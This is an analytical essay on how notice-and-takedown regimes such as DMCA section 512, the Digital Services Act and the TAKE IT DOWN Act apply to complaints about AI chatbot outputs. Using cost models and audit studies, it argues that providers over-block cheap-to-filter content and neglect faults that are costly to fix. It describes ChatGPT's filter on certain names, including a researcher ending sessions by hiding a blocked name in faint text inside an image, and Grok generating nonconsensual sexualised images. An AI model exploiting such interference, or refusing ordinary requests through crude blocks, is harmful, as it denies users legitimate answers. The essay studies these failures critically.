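Litigants such as Battle and Starbuck already use notices to support lawsuits over AI outputs. A warning about a particular falsehood strengthens a defamation claim, so this use doesn't suggest bad faith.

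But a claim for continuing harm is weaker if the company repairs the fault promptly, so a person who mainly wants a lawsuit has some reason to write a vague letter, send it to an address where engineers won't see it, and wait. I know of no AI case in which a claimant has been shown to have done this. A rule like Article 16(3) of the Digital Services Act, under which only specific notices count as giving the company knowledge, would remove most of the incentive.

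False or selective notices from rival developers are still a prediction. The T-shirt case suggests the motive, but a rival AI company would not need to lie. It could ask a competitor's model 100,000 questions and, if the model gave a dangerous answer once per 1,000 questions, report about 100 genuine failures. Suppose the rival's own model fails five times as often, but only ten of its users complain. A regulator who compared the totals would think the safer model was ten times worse. Every report would be true, so checking each one would not correct the mistake. The regulator would also need to know how many questions the sender had asked.

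People who want true facts about themselves blocked are a more likely source of false notices, because they already send such notices to search engines. Henderson and colleagues warned in 2023 that these people would do the same with AI. In the best-known AI complaints, however, the statements about Hood, Battle and Walters were false. If a company responds to such complaints by blocking a person's name entirely, it gives people with something to hide a reason to complain. They may not need to contact the AI company, because a false copyright notice that removes an article from search results could also keep it out of the answers of a chatbot that relies on that search engine for current information.

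A political campaign could ask its supporters to flag every unflattering answer about its candidate, or it could publish the worst answers and describe them as typical. This is also a prediction, though copyright notices have already disrupted political reporting, as in Waltham. Starbuck is a political activist, but he is complaining about statements about himself, not running a flagging campaign.

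All of these senders could fabricate evidence more easily than Eliminalia did. A sender can edit a screenshot, or tell a chatbot to pretend that a tenfold dose is correct and then crop out the instruction. The company can compare the screenshot with its record of the conversation, if it has kept one and can find it, but a regulator who receives only the cropped image can't make that comparison.

### An interested sender may be right

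Copyright takedown relies on notices from senders with a stake in the outcome, including enforcement companies that are paid to get material removed. Yet only a small share of the automated requests that Urban and colleagues examined clearly targeted the wrong work. Senders with a financial interest have a reason to lie, but they also have a reason to pay for the searches that find real infringements.

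The same could be true of AI. A rival developer has staff who know how models fail and a budget for testing them, so it may find a dangerous answer long before an ordinary user does. Even if half of rivals' notices were false or misleading, a company that rejected them all would leave the faults reported in the other half unrepaired. The company also has a motive to dismiss accurate reports as attacks, because doing so saves it money and embarrassment.

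The judge in the Channel 781 case refused to let the station's alleged motive decide the matter, and that reasoning suits AI complaints better than it suited that case. If a rival reports that an AI answer gave ten times the correct dose, the reviewer can check the dose regardless of the rival's motive. The motive is more useful for deciding what else to check. A reviewer might ask a rival for the complete conversation and the number of attempts. If someone complains that a statement about them is false, the reviewer might look for an independent record before blocking it.

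## Why providers remove too much, and when they do too little

False notices succeed when the company that receives them acts without checking. A company often has a good financial reason not to check, because checking costs money and others bear most of the harm from a mistaken removal. For the same reason, it may ignore a true notice if acting on it would be expensive.

### The cheapest response

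Suppose a provider cares only about its own costs. Its response to a notice then depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the notice is valid;
- *L*, what the provider pays for leaving up material after a valid notice, for example in damages or fines;
- *v*, what the provider loses by removing the material;
- *c*, the cost of reviewing the notice.

The provider loses *v* if it removes the material unread, and its expected cost is *pL* if it ignores the notice. A perfect review costs *c*, plus *v* if the notice is valid, so its expected cost is *c + pv*. This assumes that *v* is less than *L*, so that removal is the cheaper response to a valid notice. If *v* is larger than *L*, the provider will leave the material up even when the notice is valid, and the expected cost of reviewing is *c + pL*.

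Suppose a web host thinks a notice has a 70 percent chance of being valid. Leaving up infringing material would cost it $1,000, removing the picture would lose it 10 cents of advertising, and reviewing the notice would cost $5. Now suppose an AI company gets a notice with the same chance of being valid, the same cost for wrongly ignoring it, and the same review cost, but acting on it means changing the model, which would cost $500,000. All these numbers are invented.

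| Response | Web host (*v* = $0.10) | AI company (*v* = $500,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Act without reviewing | $0.10 | $500,000 |
| Ignore the notice | $700 | $700 |
| Review, then take the cheaper course | $5.07 | $705 |

The host removes the picture without reviewing the notice. It would do the same even if it thought that only one notice in 5,000 was valid, because ignoring the notice would still cost it 20 cents on average, while removing a picture over an invalid notice costs it 10 cents. A review would save the host those 10 cents only when the notice is invalid, which is 30 percent of the time, so a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than 3 cents.

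The AI company ignores the notice without reviewing it, because it would not change the model even if a review confirmed the fault.

A provider with these costs reviews a notice only when *v* lies in a middle range:

*c / (1 − p) < v < L − c / p*

In this example, that range is about $17 to $993. Cheaper reviews widen it at both ends, but the upper end can never exceed *L*. Better reviewing therefore helps reduce mistaken removals, but it will not persuade a company to make a $500,000 repair to avoid a $1,000 loss.

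If valid notices are rare, the range in which review is worthwhile disappears. Suppose that only one flag in 1,000 concerns something serious, as in the earlier triage example. Ignoring a flag then costs the company $1 on average, so a $5 review is never worthwhile. Unless software can cheaply sort the flags first, the company acts on a flag without reading it when acting costs less than $1, and ignores the rest.

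None of the four quantities includes the uploader's loss. If a wrongful removal costs an uploader $200, the host's policy saves the host about $5 per notice but costs uploaders an average of $60. Similarly, *L* includes the harm to a victim only to the extent that courts, regulators or customers make the provider pay for it.

Removing content can cost a host money, as Google found when false notices lost it business from a large retailer. But that loss became visible only later, and there would have been no reason to expect it when staff or software handled a single notice.

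### Invalid notices sent as tests

Several researchers have tested whether hosts behave this way by sending them notices that a careful reader would reject. In 2004 Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is long out of copyright, with one British and one American internet provider. They then complained on behalf of an invented Mill foundation. The British provider removed the text. The American provider asked for the formal statements that section 512 requires, and the researchers stopped there.

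In their review of takedown research for CREATe, Erickson and Kretschmer write that providers in this test removed the material in nearly all cases. The test involved only two companies, which is too few to support that claim, and only one of them removed anything. The American company's request stopped three academics who were unwilling to swear to a falsehood, but it would not have stopped the T-shirt sellers, who swore falsely with every notice.

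Sjoera Nas, of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, ran a larger test the same year. She posted an 1871 text by the Dutch writer Multatuli, who died in 1887, with ten Dutch providers. She then complained to them from a free email account in the name of an invented literary society. Seven providers removed the text, and one also gave the complainant its customer's personal details. Even if Nas had chosen the providers at random, seven removals out of ten would be consistent with a true removal rate anywhere between about 35 and 93 percent.

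In 2011, Rishabh Dara sent flawed takedown notices to seven online services in India for a Centre for Internet and Society study. New Indian rules had just given services 36 hours to act on complaints about many loosely defined kinds of content. Six of the seven services removed more than the law required. Dara's notices raised several kinds of legal claim, so his results suggest that excessive removal extends beyond copyright complaints.

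Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren got more mixed results from Israeli video- and image-sharing sites. They uploaded infringing and non-infringing material they had made for the study, and recorded what each site did at upload and after a complaint. Some sites removed plainly lawful material as soon as somebody complained, while others left infringing material up after a notice. A user could not have predicted the outcome, and a single set of values for *v* and *L* would not explain such inconsistency.

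These tests were small. The researchers picked the companies themselves and used material that no real customer depended on, so the hosts had little to lose by removing it. The Dutch and British results are more than 20 years old and predate the automated notices that large services now handle. The tests show that a false notice can work at ordinary companies in several countries. They don't show what share of real removals are mistaken, because that also depends on how many false notices people send.

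A larger study by Erickson and Kretschmer has the opposite weakness. Its sample is big enough, but nobody knows how many of the removals were wrong. The study followed 1,839 music video parodies uploaded in 2012, many of which copyright exceptions should have protected. Over four years 40.8 percent disappeared, but copyright notices accounted for only some of those losses, and a parody can still infringe. A laboratory experiment by Fiala and Husovec gives better evidence that the incentives matter. In it, people playing providers tended to remove too much.

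### The same images, reported two ways

The calculation also implies that a provider will ignore valid notices when *L* is close to zero, even if removal costs it almost nothing. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X. The researchers used AI to generate nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and checked with facial recognition software and reverse-image searches that none resembled a real person. They posted each picture ten times, using ten new accounts. Posing as the women, they reported 25 of the posts as copyright violations and 25 as non-consensual nudity.

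X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, the first after about 13, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In the other group, it removed none of the pictures in three weeks and did not contact the accounts that had posted them.

The pictures were the same in both groups, so X had as much to lose by removing one group as the other. The main difference was legal. X risked losing its safe harbour if it ignored a copyright notice, whereas the nudity reports relied on X's own policy, which no regulator enforced. Qiwei Li, the lead author, concludes that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*).

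The two groups of reports differed in other ways. The copyright form required a street address, a legal declaration and a link to the original picture, while the nudity form asked for official identification. The researchers also lengthened the copyright message after X responded to a short one in a pilot by asking for more information. X allows consensual nudity, and the posts carried pornographic hashtags, so a reviewer of a nudity report had to work out whether the woman had consented. That makes the review harder and may make the claim seem less credible.

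The 50 reports amount to fewer than 50 independent tests, because X seemed to handle the copyright reports in batches and removed all the pictures of one woman within minutes of each other. The study also covered only one platform and only pictures of young white women. But chance does not explain a result of 25 removals to none, and the posts in both groups had equally small audiences, averaging about eight views over three weeks. The law is the most plausible explanation for most of the difference, though some of it may come from the forms.

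The copyright half of the audit is also a test-notice study, larger than Nas's. The five women who claimed to own the pictures were fictional, and the researchers had generated their addresses at random. In the pilot, X had checked that a notice contained the right statements, but it never discovered that the claimants did not exist. An impostor would have had pictures removed as quickly as a real victim.

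Copyright notices do not work this quickly everywhere, either. In *A Law of One's Own*, a companion study of copyright reports about intimate images, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that web hosts removed only 4 percent of the reported URLs within 48 hours. The sites victims reported most often were small. A small site may be hard for an American court to reach, and one that makes its money from such images has much more to lose by removing them than X did.

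### The 48-hour law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives reports of intimate images the legal force that the nudity reports to X lacked. It became law on 19 May 2025, and since 19 May 2026 platforms have had to remove an image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours, after receiving a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. In the pilot for the X audit, reporting one copy of a picture had left its duplicates online.

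A removal request under the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a brief statement that the person shown believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. An authorised representative can send it. The statement need not be under penalty of perjury, and the Act has no equivalent of section 512(f) for people who lie.

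The Act also has no counter-notice process, so a platform doesn't have to tell the uploader about the removal, wait for a reply or put the image back. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) suggests that Congress may have omitted counter-notice on purpose, to spare victims further harm. A victim might well not want to argue with the person who posted the picture. But if a rival falsely reports an adult performer's pictures of herself, the Act gives her no procedure for getting them restored.

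The removal duty may also cover more content than the criminal ban in the same law. To convict somebody of publishing an intimate image of an adult, prosecutors must show that what it depicts is not a matter of public concern, but the removal section doesn't mention public concern. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, also describes the removal system as covering a potentially broader range of content.

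The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. According to the FTC (2026), a platform that violates the duty may face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. If the agency penalised only one ignored request in 1,000, the expected penalty for ignoring a request would be about $53, or 530 times the 10 cents that the host in the example loses by removing a picture.

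A platform that removes a lawful image by mistake faces much less legal risk. The Act protects it from claims over a good-faith removal, as long as the removal was based on facts or circumstances that made the unlawful publication apparent. That condition gives a platform some reason to check an image before removing it. But it matters only if the uploader sues, and few people would sue over one picture. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, that the law creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She is particularly worried about false reports against trans people, sex workers and political speech.

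She also expects enforcement to be politically uneven, with few consequences for platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X. If she is right, *L* will differ between platforms under the same statute. A favoured company could keep ignoring valid requests while a vulnerable one removed lawful pictures to be safe.

So far there is better evidence that platforms have set up complaint channels than that they use them well. The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies, including X, Meta and TikTok, before the deadline and opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May and found some way to report synthetic intimate images on all but one, Apple's App Store. Some of the forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's seemed to require an account. Indicator did not test whether the companies removed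 anything.

In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026), which directs people to the complaints website if a platform misses the 48-hour deadline. The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn pictures of clothed people into sexual images, because the companies appeared to have no removal process. The letter states that it is not a formal finding of a violation.

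The Justice Department has used the Act's criminal provisions more forcefully. In June it seized several sites that published deepfake nudes, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the law, calls these the first domain seizures under the Act in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. The seizures are little evidence of how a general platform will treat a doubtful request, because these sites existed to publish fake nudes. To judge that, somebody would have to repeat the X audit with both valid and invalid requests.

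### Removing the picture and leaving the generator

On X, users can reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok, the company's chatbot, to alter it, and Grok both makes the new image and publishes it in the same public thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They used an AI model and human annotators to analyse some 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image, and estimated that 2.94 to 3.05 percent of these contained a sexualised picture of a real person made without consent. Private individuals made up 22.7 percent of the targets.

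By then Grok's owner, xAI, was under heavy pressure. The law firm McCarter & English lists a demand from 35 state and territorial attorneys general that xAI disable Grok's ability to make such images, a police search of X's Paris offices, and temporary bans on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia. Fontana and colleagues still found the images throughout their five weeks of data.

This looks like the right-hand column of the table, in which a company leaves alone a fault that is expensive to fix, but the study can't prove that. Its sample contains only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so it doesn't measure how often Grok refused, and it has no comparable figures from before the pressure began. xAI may have reduced the problem without ending it. The cost of a full fix is also unknown, and would include lost business from users who want the feature.

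The TAKE IT DOWN Act would not necessarily change the result. It requires X to remove a reported picture and its known identical copies within 48 hours, but not to stop Grok from making another. Fontana and colleagues found that users often asked for small edits, such as a more revealing outfit or a different pose. Each edit produces a new picture that the victim has to find and report.

A chatbot that answers in private may fall outside the removal duty. The Act covers services that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, and services that publish or host nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of business. The warning letters show that FTC staff think a dedicated nudify tool can qualify. It is much less clear whether a general chatbot qualifies if it only occasionally makes such an image for one user.

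### Names that ChatGPT would not print

OpenAI has provided the clearest example of the opposite failure. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. It would start a reply, break off with an error message and end the conversation. People tried other names and found several more with the same effect. In Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, Benj Edwards (2024) listed Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

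ChatGPT had falsely described Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted briber. It had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, an American law professor, and a newspaper article about the scandal. Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, had asked OpenAI to delete information about him. The reason for blocking the name of Zittrain, also a law professor, was less clear.

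The filter seems to have worked outside the language model, by stopping any reply that contained one of the names. It affected the ChatGPT website but not developers who used OpenAI's models through the programming interface. Volokh had proposed something much narrower, a table of particular false assertions about a person. OpenAI's filter also blocked true statements about Hood, including that he had helped to expose the bribery, and statements about anyone else with the same name. Edwards gives the example of a teacher who wants help with a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer.

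The block also let outsiders interfere with ChatGPT. A researcher showed that he could stop a session by hiding the name in faint type inside an image. A website owner could have tried something similar to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

OpenAI had little to lose from the filter. Hood had threatened to sue, so *L* was substantial, and few customers would leave because a chatbot could not discuss one Australian mayor. The people with a strong interest in an accurate answer, such as Hood's voters and other people called Brian Hood, had no part in the decision. Turley had not sued, and said that OpenAI had never contacted him about the problem. Even the person a block is meant to protect might learn of it only from a stranger's experiment.

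OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and restored the name within days. For the other blocked names, it gave only a general explanation about protecting people's privacy. It had not published a list, so outsiders could find blocked names only by trial and error. They were most likely to try famous names, so the known cases may not be typical.

A complaint from earlier that year helps explain why a company might choose such a crude remedy. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date inside the model and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person.

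Web search has since given OpenAI a less damaging option than blocking a person's name. In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his own children. By then ChatGPT was searching the internet for information about people, and noyb acknowledged that it no longer repeated the story about Holmen. But noyb argued that the falsehood might still be inside the model, in which case a version that answered without searching could produce it again. OpenAI improved the answer without blocking Holmen's name, but that doesn't prove it has repaired the underlying fault.

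### A cheap filter and an expensive repair

Names are unusually easy to filter because a program only has to match a few letters. Drug names and book titles are about as easy. AI companies that face legal pressure over notices will probably over-block in these areas, since filters are little burden to them and the side effects mainly affect people who never complained.

Other faults can't be caught by matching a word. A chatbot might agree too readily with users who describe delusions, or miscalculate doses of hundreds of medicines for patients with kidney disease. To fix either, the provider would have to change how the model behaves and then test that the change had not made something else worse. Providers are more likely to neglect these faults, even when the notices are accurate and the harm is serious.

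Liability will probably push companies in the same direction. The known names on OpenAI's list included a mayor who had threatened to sue, two law professors and a privacy regulator, all of whom could plausibly cause the company legal trouble. Someone who reports a wrong dose that nobody took has no damages to claim, so the expected cost of ignoring the report may be close to zero, even though the same error could kill a later patient.

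The two failures can also occur together. In the earlier negligence example, blocking the tenfold dose cost $50,000, including the inconvenience to nurses and other users. Suppose the company bears only $2,000 of this, while a proper repair to the model would cost it $500,000. With *L* still at $1,000, three valid notices are enough to make the block worthwhile, but the repair needs more than 500. The company therefore blocks questions about the drug, the nurse loses her correct answers, and the model still makes the error whenever somebody's wording gets past the filter.

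The block also makes the repair less likely. If it stops 90 percent of the wrong answers, it removes about 90 percent of the company's remaining liability. The company would then put off the repair until the fault had become about ten times as costly.

A company that handles each notice separately may not repair a fault even when doing so would save money. Each valid notice adds to the cost of leaving the fault in place, but the company pays for the repair only once. If each valid notice represents a $1,000 loss and the repair costs $500,000, then 600 valid notices about the same fault justify the repair. A reviewer who looks at them one at a time compares $1,000 with $500,000 and rejects the repair every time. The company therefore needs to group notices about the same fault to make a sensible decision about repairs, as well as to triage efficiently.

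Companies also have reasons to act beyond the notices they receive, such as their reputation, their customers and their employees' own standards. These can raise *L* well above the legal penalty, and may be why OpenAI accepts notices about generated answers that the law may not require it to process. But these reasons are strongest when a fault attracts publicity. OpenAI restored David Mayer's name within days of the news stories, while CCDH's researchers heard almost nothing back after reporting harmful answers without publicity.

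The prediction is easy to test if companies record what remedy each notice would need. If it is right, companies will act within hours or days on complaints that a filter can satisfy and take months over complaints that require a change to the model, even when reviewers rate the second group as more dangerous. If companies instead repair the more dangerous faults faster, whatever the cost, something other than the four quantities determines their decisions.

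## Why few people contest a removal

Removal without review would do less damage if the people affected objected. The American procedure relies on them to object. A host can take material down without judging the claim because the uploader can respond with a counter-notice, but hardly any uploaders do.

Urban and colleagues heard from nearly three dozen services and notice senders, and only one received more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Many received none, including some large services that handled thousands of takedown notices. One rightsholder had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two resulted from the rightsholder's clerical errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites that had no reason to fear an American lawsuit.

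The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Report*, published in 2020, collected conflicting accounts of how often users contest removals. The film studios' association called the number of counter-notices "extremely small", while Sony complained of "a very large number of improper put-backs" and Warner Music said that users kept getting its recordings unblocked on YouTube. The Office did not resolve the conflict. Part of the difference may be that the companies were counting different things, because YouTube runs its own dispute system alongside the statutory one.

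### Half a percent disputed, two-thirds successful

That system is part of Content ID, software that compares uploads with reference files from approved rightsholders. When it finds a match, it makes a claim that lets the rightsholder block the video, track it or collect its advertising revenue. Rightsholders chose the revenue in more than 90 percent of claims in 2025, so most claims do not remove the video.

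According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, uploaders disputed 12.8 million of that year's 2.5 billion claims, or 0.51 percent, and won 67 percent of the disputes. The people who dispute a claim are not a random sample of the people who receive one, so neither the dispute rate nor the success rate shows what share of all claims were wrong.

The share of all claims that are wrong is

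*e = D × S / w*

Here *D* is the share of claims that uploaders dispute, *S* is the share of disputed claims that are wrong, and *w* is the share of wrong claims that somebody disputes. YouTube publishes *D* and something close to *S*, but it does not know *w*, and the answer depends almost entirely on *w*.

| Share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute | Share of all 2025 claims that are wrong | Number of wrong claims |
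|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35% | 8.7 million |
| One in 10 | 3.5% | 87 million |
| One in 100 | 35% | 870 million |

Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, took the first edition of these figures as evidence that "overblocking is real". Uploaders had won 60 percent of 3.7 million disputes in six months, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. More than two million abandoned claims are good evidence that many claims are wrong, but we can't infer from them what fraction of all claims is wrong.

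Even *S* is uncertain, because no neutral party decides these disputes. The uploader wins if the claimant withdraws or doesn't reply within 30 days, so some uploaders win against sound claims that were not worth defending. The claimant can also reject the dispute. According to YouTube, claimants did this 1.4 million times in the second half of 2023, and 94 percent of those uploaders then gave up. Yet 54 percent of the appeals in that period succeeded, as did 75 percent in 2025, so some of the uploaders who gave up would probably have won.

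Dispute rates are more useful for comparing one kind of notice with another. In late 2023, uploaders filed counter-notices against 7.5 percent of removals requested through YouTube's public webform, but against fewer than 2 percent of those requested through its two more restricted tools. The rate of attempted abuse was also more than ten times higher for the webform than for the other tools, so people seem to object more often where the notices are worse. An AI company could learn something from a sudden rise in objections to one kind of block, even if it could learn little from the usual level.

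By 2025 the webform figure had reached 9.9 percent, or about 267,000 counter-notices, far more than the handful that other services described a decade earlier. YouTube probably refused to forward many of them, as it did with 76 percent of counter-notices in late 2023. Some uploaders, for instance, had left out an address or had written only "I gave credit to the copyright owner".

Measuring errors directly requires uploading material whose copyright status is already known. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this with several thousand videos in *Out of Tune*. They call the matching technology advanced and distinguish it from the institutional arrangements around it. YouTube gives an example of how those arrangements can fail. A news channel supplied public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as its own, and Content ID then made claims against everyone else who had used it, including NASA.

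### Reasons to stay silent

Some people don't contest a removal because they never learn of it. Section 512 requires hosts to tell an uploader about a removal, but it doesn't require search engines to tell a page's owner. The procedure therefore offers no counter-notice to the owners of the pages named in the five billion requests that Google Search received in 2025. Press Gazette had to find out for itself that its casino article had disappeared from the results.

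Those who do get a message often find it frightening. Services told Urban and colleagues that a typical target has "little or no knowledge of copyright law", and one described the language of the notices as "really threatening". Several services were reluctant to encourage users to reply even to a plainly invalid notice, because a reply might set an ordinary person against a media company's lawyers. A court can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, but the sender of a false notice owes only the damages the victim can prove. Someone who sees a one in 10,000 chance of losing $150,000 faces an expected loss of $15, more than many home videos will earn.

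A counter-notice also gives the uploader's name and address to the complainant. One service had seen allegedly abusive ex-husbands file complaints about their former wives' pictures to get the women's current addresses. It suggested a proxy service that would let users contest a complaint without revealing their identity to the complainant, while still accepting legal responsibility if found liable. Such a proxy might have helped the YouTuber who was swatted after answering Christopher Brady's false notices.

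Contesting a removal is also slow. Some large services remove material within minutes, but by law it stays down for at least ten business days after a counter-notice. John McCain's presidential campaign faced this delay in October 2008, when YouTube took down several of its advertisements weeks before the election. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that the period is too long for lawful speech and too short for a copyright owner to prepare a federal lawsuit, and suggests that Congress consider another way to resolve disputes. Even after the wait, the material may stay down, since many services reserve the right in their terms not to restore it.

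Most removed items aren't worth the trouble of contesting. A service that closes accounts after three strikes told Urban's team that users typically ignore the first two notices and become "much more animated" about the third. They could object each time, but only the third notice put their accounts at risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online*, argues that people who depend on YouTube for an audience will give up revenue and repeatedly re-edit lawful videos to avoid any risk to their accounts.

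These risks most deter people with something to lose. A pirate in a country that American courts can't reach risks nothing by falsely swearing that he owns a film, and can get it restored unless the studio sues him. The few counter-notices that services receive may therefore come disproportionately from people making false claims, which gives services another reason to distrust counter-notices.

Rightsholders have a simpler explanation, which is that most targets stay silent because the notice was correct. The Authors Guild told the Copyright Office that misrepresentations are "incredibly rare". A great many notices must be correct. Even in the sample that critics of takedown cite most often, only 4.2 percent of requests clearly targeted the wrong work, and someone caught sharing a pirated film has no grounds to contest the removal. But frightened or uninformed people would also stay silent,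 so silence alone can't show which explanation accounts for more cases.

The Copyright Office concedes that nobody can establish the true rate of inaccurate notices. But elsewhere in the same report, it suggests that repeated notices against one user, "absent counter-notices", should make a service aware of infringement and so oblige it to act. That would treat a user's failure to answer as evidence against her. An AI company would make the same mistake if it assumed a block was harmless because nobody had complained.

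### Easier complaints in Europe

The Digital Services Act makes objecting easier. Under Article 20, an uploader can complain to the platform without accepting a court's jurisdiction or sending her address to her accuser. Under Article 21, she can take the dispute to a certified independent body, although its decision does not bind the platform. The person who sent the notice can also use both routes.

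*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) summarises a European Commission review from February 2026, which found that users had contested 165 million moderation decisions internally, with the platforms themselves. The platforms reversed about 30 percent of these, or nearly 50 million. The review counted only some 1,800 cases at outside bodies.

Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that hears disputes about six social media services, received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and decided more than 10,000, according to RTÉ. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in the last month of that period as in the first. The service is free for users, and the platforms pay a fee for each case. Many more people might use it if they knew about it. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) reports the centre's complaint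 that platforms make weak efforts to inform users of their right to use it.

Appeals Centre Europe's reversal rates need to be read as carefully as YouTube's. The centre overturned more than three-quarters of the platforms' decisions in its first 1,500 rulings, but Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* points out that it did not find all of those decisions incorrect, since it ruled against some platforms by default. The centre says that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are still unable or unwilling to hand over the content it needs to review.

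Many of these disputes are about material that stayed up. Euronews (2026) reports that the centre reviewed 1,400 platform decisions to leave reported hate speech online and overturned 70 percent of them. Those reversals are evidence of too little removal, so counting them with successful appeals against takedowns would overstate overblocking.

### Who would object to a block on a chatbot?

Suppose a company responds to the woman's report of a tenfold dose by blocking every question about that heart medicine. The company is the only party sure to know about the block. It has some interest in keeping its product useful, but it chose the block because fixing the error would have cost more, so it is unlikely to contest its own decision.

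The AI developer may also lack the facts that an objector would bring. YouTube forwards counter-notices partly because it cannot tell whether an uploader has a licence, which the uploader would know. Similarly, an engineer who sets a filter may not know how often nurses need to check a dose it blocks, or how many other people are called Brian Hood.

A nurse who asks about the medicine will at least see a refusal, but she can't tell whether a complaint led to it, whether it was ordinary caution, or whether another wording would work. If the company instead instructs the model to give a vague answer and recommend a pharmacist, she may not realise that anything is missing. People discovered the block on David Mayer's name only because it abruptly ended the conversation.

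Later users have even less reason to object, because each loses so little. If 10,000 nurses each spend five extra minutes looking up the dose elsewhere, together they lose more than 800 hours, but it wouldn't make sense for any one of them to spend an hour on a complaint to save five minutes. Even uploaders rarely object when their videos are removed, though they bear most of the loss themselves.

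As with the torrent sites, the most determined objectors to a block on a dangerous subject may be the people it is meant to stop. If questions about a toxic chemical are blocked, chemistry teachers will look in a textbook, while would-be poisoners may protest at length, so counting objections would be a poor way to decide whether to lift the block.

Competition partly makes up for how few people contest removals. A chatbot that refuses too much loses customers, and businesses that test a model on their own work will notice when answers disappear. This probably limits broad blocks, but it does much less for people affected by a narrow one, such as a teacher whose pupil has the blocked name David Mayer.

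The European remedies don't fill the gap. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not by itself bring it under them. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists the types of dispute the centre accepts, and these cover posts, pages, groups and accounts on services such as Facebook and TikTok, but not answers that a chatbot never gave.

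### Substitutes for the missing objector

One substitute is a public log of blocks, so that people affected by a block can at least find out why it happened. Lumen is a version of this for copyright, but contributing is voluntary, and in 2016 Urban and colleagues found only two major contributors, Google and Twitter. Other services cited the cost, and several feared that publishing their notices would attract more notices or lawsuits.

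A log can also spread what it records. The head of the Copyright Alliance told Congress in 2014 that Lumen had become the largest collection of links to infringing material on the internet, and Lumen later removed its notice pages from search results. The problem would be worse for AI, since a list of blocked prompts could serve as a guide to misuse and a list of blocked names would draw attention to the people on it. A company could avoid much of this by publishing only the subject, date and reason for each block. No AI company appears to keep a public log of this kind.

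Researchers could object on behalf of users who don't know what they have lost. They can already put hundreds of harmless questions to a chatbot and count the refusals, which is better evidence than any one user could offer. But they lack standing, meaning a right to have the company consider their evidence and give a reasoned decision. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. That should help them investigate ChatGPT's search function once the new duties for that service begin in January 2027, but it gives them no right to have a block reviewed.

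The third possibility is an advocate for the lost uses. The American court that approves secret surveillance can appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy, because the people under surveillance cannot appear. No AI company or regulator seems to have created such a post for blocked outputs. Article 86 of the Digital Services Act comes closest, by allowing users to authorise an organisation to exercise their rights, but users must first know about the loss.

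Users can go unheard even when officials try to consult everyone. The Copyright Office collected comments for years for its 2020 report, but critics said the report largely ignored how takedowns affect users. Project DISCO's *Copyright Office Recognizes Section 512’s Impact on Users* credits the Office with correcting this in a letter a month later, after two senators asked follow-up questions.

An advocate could not contest every filter, and a small company could hardly afford to hire one. The role would make most sense for blocks that cover a whole subject, such as all questions about a medicine. The advocate would also need a log of blocks, which could be confidential, to know which ones to contest.

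## What a developer can do when the fault is in the model

Deleting the woman's conversation would not stop the chatbot from giving the tenfold dose again, because a language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to compose a new reply to each prompt and has no file of answers for staff to correct. Henderson and colleagues point out that a model can produce harmful text even if it never trained on any one problematic text, so there may be no bad page to delete from the training data either. Deleting the conversation might also delay a repair, because the conversation is the best record of how to reproduce the fault.

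Henderson's group found no easy or perfect technical fix, only ways to reduce the risk. The table lists eight remedies, from the narrowest in effect to the broadest. The times are rough estimates, except those for changing the instructions and returning to an earlier model, which come from OpenAI's experience in 2025.

| Remedy | Time | What it misses | Harmless use it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a shared output | Minutes | Every later answer | Almost none |
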